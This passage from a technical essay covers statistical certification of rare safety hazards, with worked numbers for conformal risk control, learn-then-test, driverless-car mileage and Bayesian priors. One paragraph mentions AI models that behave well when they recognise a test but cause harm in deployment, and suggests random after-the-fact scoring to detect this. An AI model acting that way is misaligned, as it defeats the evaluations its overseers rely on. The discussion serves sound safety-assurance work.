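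These limits are far looser than an operator would accept for collisions. The theorem also covers only exact weights, but the experiments used estimated ones because exact weights would take too long to compute. The method works best when each case involves one choice. If a policy chose 100 steering commands per trip and made each 10% more likely than before, the trip's likelihood ratio would be 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Finally, Prinster and colleagues assume that the situations the system faces come from the same population as before, so their method corrects for changes in the vehicle's choices but not for changes in driving conditions, such as the onset of winter.

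### What a safety case must still defend

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It has claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. A calibrated bound can be strong evidence, but the operator must still defend the premises that connect it to the claim that the vehicle is safe enough for this warehouse:

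| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The calibration trips represent the stated use | They all took place on summer day shifts |
| The loss records the relevant harm | It leaves out forklift crashes caused by the vehicle's braking |
| The next trip is exchangeable with the calibration trips | Workers get used to the vehicle and walk closer to it |
| Nobody used the calibration trips to design the system | Engineers changed the planner after studying the collisions |
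| The deployed version is the one calibrated | A supplier updates the detector |

Engineers can easily break the fourth premise while trying to make the vehicle safer. If they study three collisions, fix the planner and rerun the same simulated trips, the collisions may disappear without the vehicle becoming much safer on new trips. Using new trips for every attempt doesn't fully solve the problem. Kimiaei and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't cover testing repeatedly until a controller passes. If each revision still has a risk just above the limit and a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 revisions passes is about 51%.

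The operator may have no control over the last premise. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models owned by other companies, which can change without notice. An operator who can't freeze the version needs a way to detect updates and a fallback until the new version has been tested.

With advanced AI models, the test itself can break exchangeability. Lee and colleagues note that a model's behavior can change qualitatively with the way it is prompted, and that some unexpected behaviors appear only in tests that resemble deployment. This sensitivity to context differs from a model deliberately behaving well when it recognizes a test, but either could invalidate a bound. Suppose an agent causes no harm in 999 obvious tests but causes harm on 5% of real tasks. CRC would accept it at a 1% limit, and the calibration data would not reveal the problem. A better approach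 is to run the agent on real tasks under supervision and choose at random afterwards which ones to score. The agent then can't behave differently on the scored tasks, although it may still behave differently because it is supervised.

Researchers disagree about how much a numerical guarantee can contribute to the top-level claim. Prinster and colleagues argue that formal guarantees given before deployment could bring machine learning closer to certification practice in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and could open up fields that have avoided it over liability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They examined part of a safety case for the claim that an AI model couldn't give meaningful help to cyberattackers. That part had only seven components, but 95% confidence in the whole part required 99.3% confidence in each component.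 They suspect that such confidence would be very hard to achieve, especially where it depends on judgements about the future, though they note that independent arguments for the same claim might make it easier.

The two positions are partly about different numbers. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a probability inside a claim, such as "at most 1% of trips end in a collision", from confidence in the argument for that claim. They use Bloomfield and Rushby's assurance method and cite the pair's advice that an argument for a probability should state it in the claim and justify it explicitly. CRC and LTT are well suited to this. LTT's error probability δ also contributes to confidence in the argument, but it accounts only for the chance of an unlucky draw of calibration trips.

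The operator has to add the doubts about the five premises to δ. If δ is 5% and the operator is 99% sure of each premise, the total doubt could be as high as 10%. To be 95% confident overall, the operator could reduce δ to 1% and would then need to be 99.2% sure of each premise. More trips can reduce δ, but they can't show that the loss measures the right harm or that next year's workers will behave like this year's.

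## How much data do rare hazards demand?

Even if all five premises hold and the warehouse vehicle never hits anyone during calibration, the operator needs a minimum number of trips before either method can accept a margin. This minimum rises steeply as the risk level falls.

### The smallest usable calibration set

Conformal risk control (CRC) accepts a setting if the observed losses plus B add up to at most (n + 1)α. With no observed loss, the condition is B ≤ (n + 1)α, so

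n ≥ B/α − 1

With fewer trips than this, no margin qualifies and the vehicle stays parked.

For learn then test (LTT), the floor comes from the exact binomial test, whose p-value after n trips without a collision is (1 − α)ⁿ. The operator therefore needs

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For small α and δ = 0.05, this is roughly 3/α. The last column of the table converts LTT's floor into time for a vehicle that makes 5,000 trips a year:

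| Risk level α | CRC, no losses | LTT, no losses, δ = 0.05 | Time to reach LTT's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 99 | 299 | 3 weeks |
| 10⁻³ | 999 | 2,995 | 7 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999,999 | 2,995,731 | 600 years |

No test that uses collision records alone can certify a vehicle in fewer trips than LTT's minimum. Any rule that certifies a vehicle after n trips without a collision will also certify one whose collision rate is just above α with probability almost (1 − α)ⁿ. If n is below LTT's minimum, that probability can exceed δ. Certifying a vehicle in fewer trips therefore requires information from another source, which enters the argument as an assumption.

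CRC needs only a third as many trips because its guarantee is weaker. With 999 trips and α = 0.1%, it allows no collisions on the calibration trips, so it picks the largest of the 999 critical margins. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the true risk for such thresholds, assuming independent cases and continuous scores. The chance that the true risk exceeds α is again (1 − α)ⁿ, here 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. The true collision rate is above 0.2% for 14% of calibration sets and above 0.3% for 5%. The average over all calibration sets is exactly 0.1%, but an operator with one calibrated vehicle can be only about 63% confident that the vehicle's rate is within the limit.

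### What raises the number

The floors assume a perfect record, one candidate margin and the sharpest available test. For α = 0.1% and δ = 0.05, LTT needs the following numbers of trips when those assumptions change:

| Situation | Trips needed |
|---|---|
| One margin, no collisions, exact test | 2,995 |
| One collision | 4,742 |
| Two collisions | 6,294 |
| 50 margins with a Bonferroni correction, no collisions | 6,905 |
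| One margin, no collisions, plain Hoeffding p-value | 1,497,867 |

Collisions are the hardest of these to avoid, because even a good vehicle will have some. A vehicle with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trips without a collision. To give that vehicle about an 80% chance of passing, the operator would need to plan a test of about 19,400 trips and allow up to 12 collisions. Under CRC, each observed collision adds 1/α trips to the number required, or 1,000 here.

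The Bonferroni correction requires 6,905 trips at each margin. A simulator can repeat the same trips at all 50 margins, but on a real warehouse floor the operator would have to drive 345,250 trips in total. Fixed-sequence testing would reduce the requirement to 2,995 trips per margin.

Severity weights increase the number of calibration trips needed because they raise B, the maximum loss. If a scraped rack has a loss of 1, a serious injury has a loss of 100, and the operator sets the limit α on average loss to 0.001 per trip, CRC needs at least 100/0.001 − 1 = 99,999 trips. That is reasonable, because the same limit allows a serious injury on only one trip in 100,000. The minimum depends only on the ratio of B to α, so rescaling the loss and the limit together doesn't reduce it.

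The Hoeffding p-value requires more trips than necessary. With no losses, it requires ln(1/δ)/(2α²) trips, which grows with the square of 1/α. For a one-in-a-million limit, that would be 1.5 trillion trips.

### Earlier results on rare failures

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before anyone applied conformal methods to robots. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait an average of 114,000 years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. If each mission counts as one case, LTT certification takes about three billion missions without a failure.

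A requirement of that order has a practical basis. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that if a system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many such systems.

Both papers also examine reliability growth models, which use past failures and repairs to predict the latest version's reliability. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where the total test time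 was 22 times the mean time to failure achieved by that point after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple Bayesian rule. An observer with no prior knowledge who has watched a system run for t hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without one. To give even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first have watched a billion.

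Self-driving cars brought the question to a wider public. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their formula is LTT's floor with a mile as the case:

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

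A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a single death. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as human drivers. CRC would need at least 92 million miles for the same benchmark, with the weaker guarantee described above.

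Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reviewed their earlier argument and found that it still held. They also pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit beyond which nobody could validate software, though other writers had credited them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much reliability an engineer can show depends on the system, the budget and the evidence available.

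### What driverless fleets have reached

Far more driverless mileage is available now than in 2016. Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. If no deaths had occurred over that distance, the 95% upper limit would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human benchmark. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles.

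Fleet operators can also gather enough data for strict per-ride limits. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state regulator's data reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. At that pace, the three million rides that LTT needs for a one-in-a-million limit would take about two months, whereas the warehouse operator would need 600 years.

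More common events are much easier to measure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles that found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, 64 events are enough to estimate a rate within about 25%. Over the same distance, human drivers would cause about half a death on average, so we could learn very little from a record without any deaths.

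Safer vehicles are also harder to assess. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). A fleet would have to drive at least 5.5 billion miles without a death to demonstrate an equally large reduction in deaths.

All these calculations treat the fleet as a single unchanging system. In the mailing-list exchange *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Strigini's summary of the RAND argument. Strigini defends the argument's conclusion but notes that it assumes the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same. A company that drives hundreds of millions of miles over several years will change its software many times.

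Pooling miles across versions still gives a valid bound on the versions' average rate, weighted by how far each one drove. If the newest version drove a tenth of the 271 million miles, its own 27 million can only show that its rate is below 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Applying the pooled bound to the newest version requires assuming that the update made nothing worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn in their 1993 paper that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit to how much less reliable it can make the system. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired system for a long time. A company that releases an update every month would never finish the two-month count of rides for any one version.

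### Oversampling dangerous trips

Most of the trips in a large calibration set are uneventful, so an operator might save effort by staging more of the dangerous ones. The likelihood-ratio weights w from weighted CRC correct for this, because the expected value of wL in calibration equals the expected value of L in deployment. The operator can run ordinary CRC on wL, whose ceiling is its largest possible value, written sup(wL). The floor becomes

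n ≥ sup(wL)/α − 1

Suppose people step out from between racks on 0.1% of trips, and the operator is sure that collisions can happen only on those trips. The operator stages such an event on half of the calibration trips, so each of those trips gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The other trips each get a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 but, by assumption, have no loss. The ceiling on weighted loss is then 0.002, and for α = 10⁻⁶ the floor drops from 999,999 calibration trips to 1,999.

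This saving depends on the claim that ordinary trips are harmless. If a collision is possible on an ordinary trip, the ceiling is 1.998 and the floor is 1,997,999 trips, twice what it was without oversampling. If every type of trip can end in a collision, no sampling plan can lower the floor below its value without oversampling. The weights average 1 over the calibration distribution, so at least one type of trip has a weight of 1 or more, which makes the ceiling at least B.

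The assumption can badly mislead the operator when a hazard is unforeseen. Suppose forklifts run into the vehicle from behind on one ordinary trip in 10,000. A calibration set with about 1,000 ordinary trips has a 90% chance of containing no such accident. In that case, the operator would claim a collision rate of one in a million, about a hundredth of the real rate. In the other 10% of cases, the set contains such an accident. Its weighted loss of 1.998 is about a thousand times the whole allowance of 0.002, so the vehicle stays parked.

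The operator also has to know the weights. If people step out on 0.3% of trips rather than the assumed 0.1%, every staged collision should have counted three times as much, and the true risk could be three times the limit.

### Calibrating on dangerous cases alone

A related approach keeps the two factors separate. If collisions happen only in dangerous situations, then

P(collision) = P(danger) × P(collision given danger)

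and a one-in-a-million limit follows from a limit of one in a thousand on each factor.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed a method of this kind for warning systems. Their main example is a car that alerts its driver when another vehicle is about to come too close. The method works as follows:

1. Collect past situations that turned out to be unsafe, judged by what actually happened.
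2. For each one, record the safety score that the system's predictor gave beforehand, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. Lower scores mean more danger.
3. In a new situation, compute the predicted score and issue an alert unless it is higher than nearly all the scores from the unsafe situations.

The system misses a dangerous situation only if that situation looked safer in advance than nearly all the past ones did. By the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction, the share of unsafe situations without an alert is at most

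ε + 1/(|A| + 1)

where ε is the method's cut-off and |A| is the number of past unsafe situations. For a 5% limit on missed warnings, the method needs more than 19 unsafe cases, and Luo and colleagues find that about 30 work well. A poor predictor leaves this guarantee intact but causes more false alarms.

Too few unsafe cases also lead to false alarms. Luo and colleagues prove that any method that uses only the ranking of the scores must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (|A| + 1) × ε*, where |A| is the number of unsafe cases and ε* is the limit on missed warnings. With nine unsafe cases and a 5% limit, at least half of all safe situations would trigger an alert. Somewhat more data can largely remove the problem. In their tests on driving data and robotic grasping, which typically used about 50 unsafe examples, the false alarm rate was below 1% in many setups.

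They contrast their floor with a standard statistical analysis based on Hoeffding's inequality, which would need 600 unsafe cases without a miss for the same 5% limit at δ = 0.05. Most of that difference comes from the inequality. An exact binomial test of a fixed threshold needs 59 such cases, about three times CRC's floor of 19.

Luo and colleagues note that their guarantee applies to each dangerous situation separately, so failures may still come in clusters. They argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but that it does matter to a company with a large fleet, since many of its warnings could fail on the same day. In two sets of real driving data, they found that failures were not strongly correlated.

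To turn a limit on missed warnings into a limit on collisions, an operator needs three more things. The first is a limit on exposure (how often danger arises), which takes little data to establish. If one dangerous event occurs in 4,742 ordinary trips, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of such events is at most 0.1%. But the rate can change after deployment, for instance if drivers who trust the alerts begin to follow other cars more closely. Second, the operator must know what happens after an alert, because a driver who gets a warning may still crash. Third, the operator's definition of danger must include every route to a collision, an assumption that oversampling also requires.

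With CRC, limiting the warehouse vehicle's probability of collision given danger to one in a thousand requires at least 999 dangerous cases. If danger arises on one trip in a thousand, an operator who waits for these cases to occur naturally needs about a million trips, which is the original floor. The method saves trips only if the operator stages dangerous events or takes them from other sites. If the events are staged, the argument depends on whether actors who step out from between racks on cue behave like workers who do so by accident.

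### Near misses and graded scores

Near misses are also tempting to measure because they happen often enough to count. If every collision also counts as a near miss, 999 trips without a near miss allow CRC to bound the risk of each at one in a thousand. A bound of one collision in a million trips also requires that at most one near miss in a thousand becomes a collision at the chosen margin. Confirming that ratio with the exact test would take 2,995 near misses at that margin without a collision. If near misses occur on one trip in a thousand, collecting that many takes about three million trips. LTT's minimum is about the same, so near misses reduce the number of trips needed only if physics or some other argument limits the ratio.

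Graded scores give more information per trip, but they don't lower CRC's floor. With no observed loss, the floor is B/α − 1 however fine the score. Graded scores help most when an engineer is comparing two systems. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) compare robot policies by how much of a task each one completes, and stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, their method needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard fixed-size tests and up to 50% fewer than methods that record only success or failure.

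That large saving applies to finding out which robot performs better. A few trials can show that a robot that completes 90% of a task is better than one that never moves, but not that either robot is safe. Snyder and colleagues note that evaluators often run only 10 to 60 trials of a robot that handles objects. Even if no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26% after 10 trials and 4.9% after 60.

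### Simulation

A computer can run three million simulated trips much faster than a vehicle can drive them. In an extreme case that Butler and Finelli calculated, a system receives one input a month in real use but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, so 16 days of testing would be enough to expect a failure at the rate they were concerned with. They didn't think accelerated testing helped with flight control, where the software receives ten or more inputs a second and testers can't run it much faster than real time.

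Faster computers have since made very large simulated tests practical. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept this as real progress but argue that it shifts the doubt to the software that runs the tests and the software that decides whether each test passed. If the collision checker overlooks light contact with a person's arm, three million trips without a recorded collision give no evidence of how often such contact happens.

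The simulator must also draw its situations from the right distribution. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for drones and race cars that checks candidate manoeuvres by sampling unknown quantities such as tyre grip, assuming that every value in the plausible range is equally likely. Suppose a manoeuvre fails only if the grip is in the lowest 1% of that range. The sampled failure rate is then about 1%, but the car fails every time on a track where the grip is that low.

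For a one-in-a-million claim, the gap between the real and simulated collision rates also has to be well under one in a million. The operator could compare real trips with simulated ones, but without further assumptions, ruling out a gap of even one in a million takes about three million real trips.

Farzaneh and Simeone cover a related technique that combines many automatically evaluated cases with a few that have true labels, which are used to correct the bias in the automatic evaluations. It works well when the error rate of interest is a few per cent. For a one-in-a-million hazard, there would have to be enough true labels to rule out even one missed collision in a million cases, so the technique would save almost none of the labelling effort.

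### Sequential tests

Sequential tests let the operator stop when the evidence is strong enough, which sounds like a way around a fixed number of trips. In the betting version, the largest allowed bet is 1/(1 − α). With that bet, each safe trip multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1/(1 − α), and the wealth reaches 1/δ when

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

With the largest bet, the minimum is the same as LTT's, 2,995 trips for α = 0.1%. That bet is also very risky, because a single collision permanently reduces the wealth to zero. A bet of 0.5 leaves some wealth after a collision, but it needs 5,993 trips even if no collisions occur.

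Stopping early saves trips mainly when the test fails. An operator who sees three collisions in the first 200 trips can abandon the margin immediately instead of driving 2,795 more. Stopping early requires assuming that, if the setting is unsafe, the expected loss on each trip, given everything that happened before it, is above α. Engineers who keep adjusting the vehicle during the test can violate this assumption, because the vehicle may be safe early on, pass, and then become dangerous.

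### Prior beliefs

Bayesian methods let the operator count evidence from before the test, such as design reviews, proofs about the planner or experience with earlier vehicles. But the result can depend mostly on a prior distribution chosen for convenience. In conservative Bayesian inference, the operator tries to limit this dependence by specifying only one or two beliefs and assuming the worst about everything else.

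In a simple version, the operator states a probability θ that the vehicle's collision rate is at most one in a million. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, goes to the rate that makes the claim hardest to support. For a claim that the rate is at most α = 0.1%, that rate is just above 0.1%, since a worse vehicle would be more likely to reveal itself. After n trips without a collision, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the claim is false. Keeping it at or below 5% requires these numbers of trips:

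| Prior belief θ | Trips without a collision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,946 |
| 80% | 1,559 |
| 90% | 748 |
| 95% | 0 |

At even odds, the prior saves only 49 trips compared with LTT. At 90% it saves three quarters of the trips LTT requires, and at 95% the operator already believes the claim strongly enough to need no trips. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993, using a different prior, that an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start. The posterior probability is also a degree of belief, so unlike δ, it doesn't limit how often the procedure certifies bad vehicles.

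Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, likewise notes that prior testing leaves bounds too high for systems such as avionics. Other grounds for confidence therefore matter, such as a good record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about it, it will succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, enough for the third row of the table. But this assumes that the new vehicle resembles the earlier ones and that all ten met the one-in-a-million rate. To show that they met this rate from their trips alone, the operator would need about three million collision-free trips for each vehicle.
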